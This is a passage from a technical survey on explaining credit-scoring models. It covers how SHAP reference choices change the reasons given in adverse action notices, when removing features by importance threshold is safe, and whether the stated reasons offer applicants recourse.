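| Delinquency | +1.87 | +0.61 |
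| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| File age | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Credit seeking | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Instalment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

On average, the random references use as much of their card limits as the applicant does, but only 54% of them have a delinquency. Delinquency therefore accounts for more than the whole gap, and the applicant's small advantages on other features offset the excess. All the similar references have a delinquency, so delinquency explains much less of the gap with them. Their utilisation is about half the applicant's, which makes revolving credit the leading reason. The lender still has to word that reason with care, because an attribution to the whole revolving-credit block does not show whether the problem is the utilisation, the balance or the limit.

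More typical cases follow the same pattern. In each run, the reason given for about 45 applicants changed from delinquency to revolving credit. These applicants averaged 1.22 late accounts and 59% utilisation. Their random references averaged 0.61 late accounts and 53% utilisation, while their similar references averaged 1.02 and 38%.

File age gives a stranger result. The applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old, yet file age adds 0.40 to the risk when the references are random. In the true formula, the share of the gap due to file age is

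[y(applicant) − y(reference)] × [0.6 − 1.7 × (u(applicant) + u(reference))]

where u is utilisation, and y is close to 1 for files much less than four years old and close to 0 for much older ones. Against a reference with a very young file and the same 53% utilisation, this comes to (0 − 1) × (0.6 − 1.7 × 1.06), or about 1.20. Sudjianto and Burakov deliberately made young files less risky at high utilisation, to test whether their methods could detect such a reversal. It is not evidence that a long credit history is bad. But a real model could learn a similar pattern by accident, and the lender might then give "length of credit history" as a reason to someone with a very long one. Nair and colleagues would prevent this by constraining the model so that a longer history never raises the predicted risk.

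### Similar applicants or a wider group

J.P. Morgan researchers Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) argue in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* that a declined customer with new accounts and no mortgage learns more from a comparison with approved customers in a similar position than from one with average customers, many of whom own homes and have older accounts. Their method uses the 100 most similar approved people as references. It also shows whether each of the customer's features is higher or lower than theirs, which a SHAP value alone does not. On three public datasets, its attributions were better than those of other versions of SHAP at indicating how to reverse a decision. The method was designed for that purpose, so the result is little evidence of whether its reasons are the principal ones.

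Comparing a declined applicant with similar approved applicants can hide the declined applicant's main problem. People who were approved despite a serious delinquency, for example, usually have some strength that made up for it. Comparing a declined applicant with them shows which strength is missing, but it plays down the delinquency that made that strength necessary.

Sudjianto and Burakov also calculated how much a block changes the odds of default once the rest of the record is known, a measure that needs no reference applicant. If the risk is 10% based on the rest of the record and 20% once the card information is added, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, and the evidence is the natural logarithm of that factor, 0.81. For the applicant in the tables, the evidence is 2.01 for delinquency and 1.05 for revolving credit. Both are warning signs, and delinquency is the stronger one, although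 it ranks second when the reference applicants are similar.

This measure also has a comparison population, because lenders see repayment only from people they approved. In the simulation, an earlier lending policy had approved 69% of applicants. Calculating the evidence from approved applicants alone raised the declined applicants' average evidence by 0.54 for revolving credit and 0.74 for delinquency.

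Sudjianto and Burakov let the lender choose the references. For an adverse action notice, a random sample of people who narrowly passed seems safer than references similar to the applicant. It is closer to the first method in the commentary, which has no similarity requirement, and it does not hide a problem that the applicant shares with similar references. Similar references are better suited to advising the applicant on what to change.

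Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution's dependence on its reference is a failure only when a researcher does not state the reference or presents the result as the only possible one. By that standard, notices are weak explanations. The sample letter in Regulation B describes the comparison only as "compared with other applicants", so a recipient cannot tell whether those were all applicants, borderline ones or people with similar files. A lender could at least record its rule for choosing references, so that a supervisor can recalculate the reasons.

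### The HELOC results

Sudjianto and Burakov also applied their methods to the HELOC data. They removed 557 records with no credit bureau information from a version with 10,000, which left 9,443. They left out the external risk estimate, divided the other 21 features into six blocks, and set their own cut-off, which approved half the borrowers. Over ten random splits of the data, the model's AUC ranged from 0.782 to 0.807.

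The table below shows each block's information value, which is its average evidence of default among defaulters minus its average among everyone else. It also shows the share of the imposed refusals for which the block was the leading reason.

| Block | Information value alone | Information value once the rest is known | Leading reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 0.40 | 0.31 | 39% |
| Revolving debt | 0.61 | 0.36 | 32% |
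| File age | 0.26 | 0.13 | 20% |
| Inquiries | 0.28 | 0.15 | 6% |
| Number and mix of accounts (trade volume) | 0.24 | 0.04 | 4% |
| Instalment debt | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0% |

Trade volume falls from 0.24 to 0.04 because the other blocks already contain about five-sixths of its information. The table also shows that how much information a block contains about default is a poor predictor of how often it is the leading reason for a refusal. Inquiries are slightly more informative than file age on both measures, but they are the leading reason less than a third as often.

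In the simulation, 32% of leading reasons changed, but there is no matching figure for the HELOC data. The HELOC data would also be a weak test, because each split had only 45 to 76 borrowers who had narrowly passed, and Sudjianto and Burakov took 30 references from them. In a group of 45, any two sets of 30 share at least 15 people, so changing the references could have only a limited effect.

The model treated the negative codes for missing values as ordinary numbers. Sudjianto and Burakov did not test other ways of handling them, so it is unclear how much the codes affected delinquency's 39% share of leading reasons.

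### Faithfulness tests that disagree

It would be convenient if a test of faithfulness could settle which explanation is right. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such tests can contradict one another. They construct a model with four features, A to D, that gives one case a score of 20. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. They then put three explanations through three tests:

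- **Infidelity** is the average squared error when the attribution predicts the effect of removing each feature. Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** is how much of the score disappears when only the top two features remain. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** is how much disappears when the top two features are removed. Higher is better.

| Attribution to A, B, C and D | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
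|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation wins one test. The calculations contain no error or noise, so more careful measurement would not remove the disagreement.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". Everyone agrees that an explanation should match what the model does, but an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a ranking of features alone does not. "Utilisation and delinquency" could mean that the refusal depended on these two features, that they were enough to cause it, or that they account for the largest shares of the score gap. Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight published tests and find that they differ in which cases they compare, what they count as a good response from the model, and how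 they combine the results. The right test depends on what the explanation is for.

Some tests of explanation methods delete or restore features in order of importance, so they also need reference values to replace the deleted features. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that how these tests rank the methods depends on the values used. A lender therefore cannot rely on such a test to choose its reference applicants, because it would first have to make much the same choice to run the test.

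Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of an adverse action notice does settle part of the question. They examine the procedure of Nair and colleagues and argue for a reference close to the cut-off. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, and it is partly meant to show applicants where they fell short of qualifying. The first method in the commentary uses the same comparison. These are good reasons, and the applicant who missed approval by 0.22 shows what can go wrong with a distant reference.

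### Dividing a joint effect

Shanklin and colleagues find no similar answer for how a lender should treat features that raise the risk only in combination. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 to the log-odds together but nothing separately. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other features. Averaging over feature orders splits the joint effect equally between credit history and utilisation.

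| Feature | Contribution when the joint effect is split | Fall in log-odds if only this feature is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 13.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, and omit the two features whose correction would help most. If the credit bureau had recorded the utilisation wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it, although fixing the error would lower the log-odds by 4.

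There is also a good case for splitting the joint effect. The contributions in the first column add up to the actual gap of 9.5, whereas the second column counts the joint effect twice. Ranking features by the effect of correcting each one alone also fails when either feature is enough to trigger the whole penalty. Suppose the model adds 4 if the applicant has a short history, high utilisation or both, and this applicant has both. Correcting only one changes nothing, so both features would get zero and the notice would omit a penalty the model applied. Splitting gives each feature 2.

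Shanklin and colleagues therefore ask lenders that split joint effects to justify using shares of the score gap to choose which reasons applicants see, rather than proposing a replacement rule. A lender could calculate both columns for every refusal and look at the cases where they differ. In this example, a notice with four reasons would avoid the problem by naming all four features. With dozens of features, the lender would still have to choose, since the commentary advises against giving more than four reasons.

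## Removing features below an importance threshold

A notice that gives an applicant four reasons leaves out every feature ranked fifth or lower for that applicant. Lenders and researchers also remove features for other purposes. A developer can drop a low-ranked feature from the model, which changes scores and sometimes decisions. The writer of a report can leave a feature out of the explanation while the model still uses it. Researchers temporarily remove features to test a ranking, reasoning that accuracy should fall most when the top features are removed.

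*φ-Table* (2025) ranks features by their average absolute SHAP value and puts only the top few into a summary table, without changing the model. This cut-off suits a report on the model as a whole, but a lender that applied it to adverse action notices could omit the main reason for the decision on a particular applicant. The CFPB commentary requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

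### Common cut-offs

The simplest rule keeps a fixed number of features. Llop Torrent, Visani and Bagli (2020), in *PSD2 AI Explainable Model for Credit Scoring*, built 106 features from bank-account transactions and balances and removed 27 that were highly correlated with others. Of the remaining 79, they kept the 20 with the highest SHAP values, because they wanted a model that people could understand. The AUC of their best model fell from 0.84 to 0.83, much less than its variation between test folds. Readability is a reason to keep few features, but not a reason to keep exactly 20. The features kept can also depend on the random seed. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, one column ranked anywhere from 15th to 61st, so a top-20 rule would keep it in some models and drop it from others.

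Another rule sets a minimum score. *ITU-DESC* (2026), which develops a dementia risk score, first drops every feature whose SHAP value is zero in all five folds of the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention a brain-imaging study that singled out features scoring at least twice the average. That cut-off depends on the other features in the data. Adding 100 useless columns would lower the average and let more features pass.

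Comparing features with random ones has a clearer justification, because a developer has no reason to keep a feature that scores no better than noise. The Boruta method adds a shuffled copy of every feature, trains a model on the real and shuffled features together, and keeps the real features that score higher in importance than the copies. *ITU-DESC* uses a SHAP version of Boruta as its second stage. *SHAPoint* (2025) also adds random features when it selects inputs for a simple heart-disease score, which reached an AUC of 0.784 with three features, compared with 0.799 for the full model. Features that score better than noise may still be redundant or too weak to be worth including.

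### A significance test

*shap-select* (Kraev, Koseoglu and colleagues, 2024) uses statistical significance instead. The method trains a model once, calculates SHAP values on separate validation data, and fits a logistic regression that predicts the real outcome from those values. It drops features whose coefficients are not significant at the 5% level. It also drops features with negative coefficients, because their SHAP values tend to push predictions the wrong way.

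The test used 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. The F1 score below combines the share of flagged transactions that were fraudulent with the share of frauds that the model flagged. The error counts were calculated from the published accuracies.

| Method | Features kept | F1 score | Errors in about 57,000 test transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| shap-select | 6 | 0.870 | 23 |
| Top 15 by SHAP | 15 | 0.869 | 23 |
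| Boruta | 11 | 0.881 | 21 |
| No selection | 30 | 0.859 | 25 |

The results in the table differ by at most four transactions, too few to show that any method is more accurate than another. They do show that removing 24 of the model's 30 features caused no obvious harm on this test. When Kraev and colleagues ran the selection again on the reduced model, removing any more features made it worse.

They found 5% a reasonable level for this dataset, but significance depends on the number of records. With millions of validation records, a negligible effect can be statistically significant, while a small lender with few defaults might fail to detect a useful one. The 5% level also applies to each feature separately, so several of 100 useless features could pass by chance.

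### From 87 features to ten

Schwartz and colleagues use a cut-off to replace the black box with a glass-box model, whose calculation people can inspect. They train XGBoost on all the features, rank them by SHAP, and train the glass-box model on the top few. Their preferred glass-box model is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature.

The data are LendingClub loans with 87 features and a default rate of about 20%. Loans up to July 2015 served for training and those from August 2015 to December 2018 for testing. The AUCs were:

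| Model | All 87 features | Top 20 by SHAP | 20 after a correlation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.6653 | – | – |
| XGBoost | 0.6687 | 0.6641 | 0.6658 |
| EBM | 0.6744 | 0.6720 | 0.6725 |

Schwartz and colleagues then plotted accuracy against the number of features and chose ten, because adding more did not substantially improve it. They describe only a training set and a test set. If the plot used the test loans, the accuracy reported for ten features is slightly overstated.

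An EBM with 20 features outperforms XGBoost with all 87, which is good news for lenders that want a readable model. The comparison is less useful for judging how much removing features hurts performance, because the EBM was already ahead before the removal. Cutting the EBM to its top 20 features lowered its score by 0.0024, which is small but about a quarter of its lead over logistic regression.

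The correlation check covers the 25 highest-ranked features. When two of them are highly correlated, Schwartz and colleagues drop the lower-ranked one unless it is in the top ten, and they repeat this until 20 remain. They protect the top ten because removing any of them often made the model worse. The check improved both models slightly. However, it comes after 62 features have been eliminated by rank. If several correlated features share their importance and all rank below 25th, they are all dropped before the check.

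The ranking also treats each yes/no column as a separate feature. In all three models, the tenth-ranked column marks borrowers who live in New York. A top-ten rule would keep that column and drop the columns for the other states, so the model could not distinguish a Texan from a Californian. If the state columns were ranked as one feature, the rule would keep or drop them together.

### A zero for every real applicant

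Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a feature's SHAP value can be zero for every real applicant even though the model treats those applicants differently because of that feature. Even a rule that drops only features with SHAP values of exactly zero can therefore remove a feature that the model uses.

In a made-up example, a lender records two features for each of 100 applicants: whether they have a credit card and how heavily they use it.

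| Credit card | Utilisation | Real applicants | Log-odds added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | 25 | +1 |
| Yes | Low | 25 | −1 |
| No | Not applicable | 50 | 0 |
| No | High | 0 | −3 |
| No | Low | 0 | +3 |
| Yes | Not applicable | 0 | 0 |

Among cardholders, high utilisation multiplies the odds of default by about 7.4 compared with low utilisation. Yet its SHAP value is zero when the software fills in absent features from the whole population.

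For a cardholder with high utilisation, the average output is 0 when neither feature is known. If utilisation comes first, the software draws the card status from all 100 applicants. Half the resulting records have a card and get +1, and half have no card and get −3, so the average falls to −1. If utilisation comes second, the average for a known cardholder is 0, and adding the high utilisation raises it to +1. The two changes, −1 and +1, average to zero, so SHAP gives utilisation a value of zero and attributes the full +1 to having a card. A notice based on SHAP would therefore give the applicant the wrong reason. Utilisation also gets zero for cardholders with low utilisation and for people without cards.

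The cause is the model's output for people who have no card but use one heavily. No such people exist, so the lender's records would not reveal the odd output.

The lender can fix this by shuffling each column separately and calculating SHAP values for the shuffled records instead of the real ones. In the example, about 25 of 100 shuffled records would combine a utilisation level with no card. Utilisation has a SHAP value of −2 or +2 in those records, which raises its global importance from 0 to 0.5. The lender doesn't need to change its SHAP software to do this.

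Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of values that shuffling could produce, the model's output does not depend on that feature for any of them. They also prove a version for small values. Suppose the model's output lies between 0 and 1, it has d features, and a feature's global SHAP value on the shuffled population is at most ε. Then there is a function that ignores the feature and satisfies

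average of (model's output − function's output)² < d² × ε

where the average is over the shuffled population. A similar result holds for KernelSHAP, a common way of approximating SHAP values, with an extra term for sampling error.

This guarantee is weak for a credit model because of the factor d², which is 529 for the 23 HELOC features. A function that always outputs 0.5 is within 0.25 of any such model on this measure, so the guarantee adds nothing unless the SHAP value is below about 0.0005. With 87 features, the SHAP value would have to be below about 0.00003.

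The average is also taken over shuffled records, so the error for real applicants could be larger, and it could be concentrated on a few of them. Shuffling can also cause the opposite error, keeping a feature that affects only impossible records. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their examples by computer search, which shows that the problem is possible but not how often it occurs in trained credit models. They offer their remedy for people who already use SHAP to remove features, but don't recommend SHAP as a first choice because better methods exist.

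### Deleting values or retraining

A lender can check a removal more directly by measuring accuracy before and after. The result depends heavily on whether it retrains the model.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with image classifiers. The original network identified 76.68% of test images correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on the damaged images reached 63.53%. The damaged images therefore still contained much of the information needed to classify them, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from their being unlike the images it was trained on.

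Hooker and colleagues also built a dataset with four informative features out of 16 and deliberately ranked the useless ones as most important. Deleting the top-ranked features from a fixed model quickly reduced its accuracy, which made the wrong ranking look right. Models retrained after the deletions lost no accuracy until all 12 useless features were gone. They therefore proposed retraining as a standard test of importance rankings, under the name ROAR (remove and retrain). ROAR has its own faults. For example, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a bias related to the blurriness of image explanations.

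For credit, the choice is whether to retrain the model after removing features, as in drop-and-retrain importance, or keep it fixed, as in permutation importance. Retraining shows whether a lender could do without a feature, but explaining a past refusal requires the fixed model.

A small loss after retraining does not show that a feature was irrelevant. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, give a formula for linear models:

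loss from dropping feature j = βⱼ² × (average squared error when the other features predict feature j)

The loss from removing a feature is small if the feature has little weight. It is also small if the other features predict it well, even if its weight is large. This may be true of the block of features on the number and mix of accounts in the HELOC data, since the other blocks contain most of the same information.

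Salih (2025), in *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features*, found the same pattern in health data. Removing the top-ranked feature, a person's general health, lowered the F1 score of a diabetes model only from 0.732 to 0.722, because related features remained. A much later removal raised the score from 0.516 to 0.672. Salih suggests that the remaining features may work better without the one removed. A simpler explanation is that the model began predicting diabetes for nearly everyone. Half the people in the sample had diabetes, so predicting it for everyone scores 0.667. A lender running this kind of test should use a measure such as AUC, which does not reward giving everyone the same prediction.

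### Two features that fall below the line together

Correlated features can each look dispensable when the lender needs at least one of them. Suppose a model has four features, each normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

log-odds of default = −3 + 0.8 × utilisation + 0.5 × inquiries + 0.4 × late payments + 0.4 × missed amounts

Late payments and missed amounts have a correlation of 0.9, and none of the other features are correlated. With population filling, the global SHAP values are 0.64 for utilisation, 0.40 for inquiries and 0.32 for each of the two payment features. A lender that drops every feature below 0.35 keeps only utilisation and inquiries.

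The table shows the average squared error in the log-odds when a new model fits the original model's output as closely as it can without the removed features.

| Features removed | Error | Share of the original variation lost |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments only | 0.03 | 2% |
| Inquiries only | 0.25 | 17% |
| Late payments and inquiries | 0.28 | 19% |
| Late payments and missed amounts | 0.61 | 41% |

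Applying the threshold rule gives the last row. If the lender removed late payments and inquiries instead, it would still keep two features but lose less than half as much. For an applicant who is average on utilisation and inquiries but two standard deviations worse than average on both payment features, the original model predicts a default risk of about 20%, compared with about 5% after the threshold removal.

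The lender would not have found the problem by retraining without each payment feature separately, since dropping either one causes a loss of only 2%. Shuffling the columns would not have helped either, since it leaves all four SHAP values the same. Removing one feature at a time and recalculating after each removal solves the problem. Once late payments are removed, the weight of missed amounts rises from 0.4 to 0.76 and its SHAP value from 0.32 to 0.61, well above the threshold. Treated as one block, the two features would have scored 0.62 from the start, almost as much as utilisation.

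Verdinelli and Wasserman describe the extreme case, in which d features are identical and only one has a nonzero weight, β, in the formula. Dropping that feature loses no information, and its Shapley value is β²/d, which approaches zero as d grows. Shapley values can also err in the other direction, giving a feature importance only because it is correlated with others. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that this undermines their use for selection. *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) uses small counterexamples to question whether the properties that make Shapley values attractive for dividing credit among features are also the right ones for choosing features.

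*MinShap* (2026) detects redundancy by taking a feature's smallest contribution, instead of its average, across the possible orders of adding features. Two exact duplicates both score zero, as they do with drop-and-retrain importance, so a lender still cannot safely delete every feature that scores zero.

### Features that decide a few cases

A feature that affects few people, like the bankruptcy flag described earlier, has low global importance however much it affects them. Suppose five applicants in 10,000 have a marker on their credit file showing that someone stole their identity and ran up the missed payments recorded there. The marker lowers their log-odds of default by 3, which reduces the model's predicted risk from 51% to 5%. Without the marker, the lender refuses them.

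If a marker changes the model's output by 3 for 5 in 10,000 applicants, relative to applicants without it, its global SHAP value is 3 × 5/10,000, or 0.0015. Almost any minimum importance threshold would remove it, and so would a rule that keeps only the top 20 features. A column of random noise could easily score higher by chance.

Retraining would not reveal the problem either. At a 5% default rate, about 9,500 of the 10,000 applicants repay. Moving five of them from low to high predicted risk can lower the AUC by at most about 0.0005, a fifth of the loss when Schwartz and colleagues cut the EBM to 20 features. The removal would look like a success by the lender's usual measures, but five people would lose access to credit because of debts they did not run up.

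To find such features, the lender has to look at the largest effects as well as the average. It can count how often each feature is among the top four reasons for a refusal and how many decisions change when the feature is removed. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) offers a cautious score that keeps features which might still matter if the inputs changed slightly. In simulations, this score separated informative features from noise slightly less well than a stricter one, as expected, since it favors keeping doubtful features. It cannot replace a count of affected applicants, because a feature can affect few applicants without its importance being in doubt.

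### A defensible procedure

*TuneAhead* (2026), a tool for predicting how well an AI model will perform after further training, contains a good core for a removal procedure. It removes the weakest feature, retrains, and accepts the removal only if the cross-validated error stays within a fixed tolerance. A lender could build on this as follows:

1. Set aside recent loans for a final test, and fix the tolerance before seeing any results.
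2. Group strongly correlated features, and all the yes/no columns that come from one original feature, into blocks.
3. Rank the blocks over several seeds and training samples, and include some random columns for comparison. If the ranking uses SHAP, calculate it on shuffled records.
4. Remove the weakest block, retrain and rank again. To shorten a block instead, remove one of its features at a time.
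5. After each removal, list the applicants whose decision or main reasons changed, and have someone review them. Keep the block if it corrects serious errors for even a few people.
6. Stop when any further removal would exceed the tolerance, then test the final model on the loans set aside.

The lender should measure the tolerance against the original model, because small losses accumulate if it compares each model only with the previous one. For example, 77 removals that each lower AUC by 0.0005 would lower it by almost 0.04 in total. The lender must base notices on the final model and each applicant's own attribution, with no global cut-off.

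This takes much more work than keeping the top ten. Removing one feature at a time to get from 87 to ten takes 77 rounds. With five folds and ten seeds per round, the lender would train 3,850 models. Someone must also read the changed cases and decide which errors are serious, because importance scores don't measure that. The lender will probably keep more features than a simple cut-off would leave, including some that matter to only a handful of applicants, and it will have to collect, check and explain them all.

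## Whether the stated reasons help applicants

A ranking can describe a refusal accurately and still be poor advice for the applicant. Applicants can use an adverse action notice to understand the decision, to find an error in their credit record, or to identify a change that would turn the refusal into an approval (recourse), and each use needs different information.

In the scorecard example, card utilisation, inquiries and a late payment all help explain why the homeowner fell 50 points short. To find an error, the homeowner also needs the recorded values, because "number of recent inquiries" doesn't show that the credit bureau counted five when there was only one. For recourse, they need to know which of the three changes would be enough to make up the 50 points.

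### Assumptions behind a list of reasons

Barocas and colleagues find four assumptions behind explanations that highlight a few features:

- A change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the real world.
- The spread of values in the training data shows how changes in different features compare.
- The features matter only for this decision.
- The model stays the same over time, responds to each feature in one direction only, and gives a yes/no answer.

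The homeowner's case breaks the first assumption because one action changes two features. If the homeowner waits just over six months without applying for credit, the inquiries clear, which adds 30 points, and the late payment becomes more than 24 months old, which adds 25. Neither change would be enough alone, but together they bring the total to 145, which is enough. An action can also improve one feature and worsen another. A better-paid job raises income but resets the length of employment, so someone who follows the advice to earn more could be refused again.

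The second assumption matters because a lender needs a common scale to say which shortfall is largest. Based on its data, one lender might treat a year in a job as equal to $5,000 of income, and another might treat it as equal to $10,000. The two could then give the same applicant different reasons, and neither scale shows which change is easier for that applicant. The third assumption matters because someone who needs the health insurance that comes with a new job should not stay in the old one to improve a credit score.

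Lenders retrain their models, so advice can go out of date while an applicant is following it. Lenders also set interest rates, and the changes that would win an expensive loan may differ from those that would win a cheap one. The lender chooses which changes to describe, and could choose the ones that lead to the more profitable loan. Barocas and colleagues see no easy solution, because tailoring the advice would require intrusive knowledge of applicants' health, families and plans, and letting applicants try out many changes would eventually reveal the model.

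### Feature responsiveness scores

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often highly ranked features offer recourse. They score each feature for each refused applicant:

responsiveness of feature j = permitted changes to j that lead to approval / all permitted changes to j

The homeowner's utilisation has two better bands it could fall into, and only one of them is enough, so utilisation scores 1/2. Inquiries and the late payment score zero. If the lender counted whole percentages instead of bands, 30 of the 72 lower values would be enough, and utilisation would score 0.42. The score therefore depends partly on how the lender divides up the feature.

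The same rules for permitted changes apply to every applicant. Applicants cannot choose their age, the number of late payments must be a whole number, and any increase in the length of an applicant's account history must also increase their age. The rules don't account for how hard a change is to make, so an applicant's real chances may be lower than the score suggests.

The HELOC version in this study has 5,842 people and 43 features, nearly all yes/no questions such as whether utilisation is at least 50%. Applicants can change 31 of them. Cheon and colleagues also used German Credit and a 120,268-borrower version of the public dataset Give Me Some Credit. For each refusal, they took the four features that SHAP or LIME ranked highest. The table shows the share of refused applicants who could be approved by changing one feature, and the share for whom each method's top four included at least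 one such feature.

| Dataset and model | One change is enough | SHAP names one | LIME names one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 25.3% | 17.7% | 6.8% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| German Credit, XGBoost | 68.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 76.0% | 56.7% | 58.2% |

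With the HELOC logistic regression, 77.3% of SHAP explanations and 92.7% of LIME explanations included no feature for which changing it alone could win approval. Much of this is because 59% of the refused applicants had no such feature. Among those who did, SHAP explanations included one for 55% of applicants and LIME explanations for 18%. Leaving out features that nobody can change raised the share of SHAP explanations that included such a feature only slightly, from 22.7% to 29.7%.

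The 59% consists of 36.8% who needed to change two or more features together and 22.2% for whom no permitted change would work. With XGBoost, the second group grew to 53.1%. An explanation that named every feature someone needed to change together might help them, but this test would count it as a failure.

The HELOC figures probably also understate recourse, because the study treats the external risk estimate as fixed. That estimate overlaps heavily with the other features, so a borrower who paid down their cards would usually improve it too. This might be enough to win approval for some of the applicants who appear to have no recourse.

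Even when changing a listed feature would win approval, the explanation can mislead an applicant about how far or in which direction to change it. In a second test, Cheon and colleagues trained XGBoost on the original numbers in Give Me Some Credit. One applicant with 99% utilisation would be approved at 66% but not at 55%. Another, with a monthly income of $4,100, could get approval only by earning at least $581 less. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that a lender's model would learn to reward a lower income, and a lender can constrain the model to prevent this. Without constraints, fewer than 7% of SHAP or LIME explanations included a feature that could win approval on its own, would still do so however far it moved past some threshold, and had to move in the expected direction.

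Cheon and colleagues propose choosing the stated reasons by responsiveness. Every reason would then offer recourse, but 59% of the refused HELOC applicants would get no reasons under the logistic regression. US lenders owe reasons to everyone they refuse, so responsiveness scores can supplement a notice but not replace it. Choosing reasons this way would also make errors in credit records harder to find. The HELOC rules treat a past 90-day late payment as unchangeable, so the explanation would never cite it, even if the bureau had recorded it by mistake.

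### A theorem about attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general limit on what an attribution can reveal about the effect of changing a feature. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has:

- **Completeness.** The shares add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output for the reference applicants.
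- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, a feature's share depends only on its own curve.

Suppose an applicant has 72% utilisation, the reference applicant has 30%, and utilisation is the only feature. Here are the log-odds of default in three possible models:

| Model | At 30% (reference) | At 60% | At 72% (applicant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −2.3 | −2 |
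| B | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| C | −3 | −2 | −2 |

SHAP gives utilisation a share of 1 in all three models. Yet cutting utilisation to 60% lowers the log-odds by 0.3 in model A, raises them by 1 in model B and has no effect in model C. The attribution correctly gives the effect of cutting utilisation to 30%, but an adverse action notice doesn't include that 30% figure.

The proof shows that a model can combine any attribution with any behaviour close to the applicant's current value, by bending as needed further away. Someone who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling, therefore faces this limit:

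chance of recognising the first behaviour + chance of recognising the second ≤ 1

Each chance is the lowest over all models with that behaviour. Tossing a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2, so the attribution guarantees nothing better.

The theorem applies only if the features have many possible values, at least some reference applicants fall outside the range of changes in question, and the type of model is flexible enough to bend within that range, as neural networks are. It does not apply to logistic regression, where the weights fix the direction of each feature's effect. Constraining a model so that higher utilisation never lowers the predicted risk rules out model B, but not A or C. The applicant then knows whether to raise or lower utilisation, but not whether a modest change would help.

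The limit applies to the worst case, so real models could be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. They shifted each feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution indicated the right direction. SHAP was close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple slopes did much better on some of the tabular data, as expected for small changes. The tests did not include boosted trees, which many credit studies use, so they are weaker evidence about those models.

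A lender has a simpler option, which is to change the feature and run the model again. For a single feature, Bilodeau and colleagues give the chance of detecting an effect as

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where n is the number of random changes tried, δ is the largest change considered, ε is the smallest effect worth detecting and L is the fastest rate at which the output can vary. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries give a 92% chance. Covering ten features jointly takes about 20,000. Tree models jump, so they have no such L, but their output changes only at split points, and the lender can check every one for a given feature.

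### Changing features in LendingClub models

In *Model Interpretation and Explainability*, Kridel, Dineen and colleagues (2024) compared feature rankings with how predictions responded when a feature's value was changed. They trained four kinds of model on 20,000 LendingClub loans, half good and half bad, and ranked the features with SHAP and other methods. Then they raised or lowered one feature for all the loans in a separate sample and recorded the average prediction.

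| Feature and model | Lowered by 20% | Unchanged | Raised by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate, logistic regression | 0.000 | 0.587 | 0.988 |
| Interest rate, boosted trees | 0.302 | 0.532 | 0.353 |
| Total payments, boosted trees | 0.531 | 0.532 | 0.486 |
| Total payments, neural network | 0.607 | 0.587 | 0.442 |

Total payments had the second-highest SHAP importance in the boosted trees, but lowering them by 20% barely changed the average prediction. In the random forest, the amount of the last payment ranked second and also had little effect. The boosted trees' average prediction fell whether the interest rate went up or down, so applicants can't tell from the rate's high rank which direction would help. In the neural network, however, the three highest-ranked features also had the three largest effects, in the same order.

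A feature can correctly rank high even if changing it by 20% has little average effect on the model's output. SHAP compares each loan with typical loans, whose values for that feature may differ by much more than 20%. Averaging can also hide large changes in opposite directions for different borrowers.

The experiment is weaker evidence about applicants because two of its three prominent features, total payments and the last payment, appear to exist only after the loan has begun, like the recoveries in the LendingClub model described earlier. The lender sets the third, the interest rate. An applicant could not act on any of these features.

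### How people read explanations

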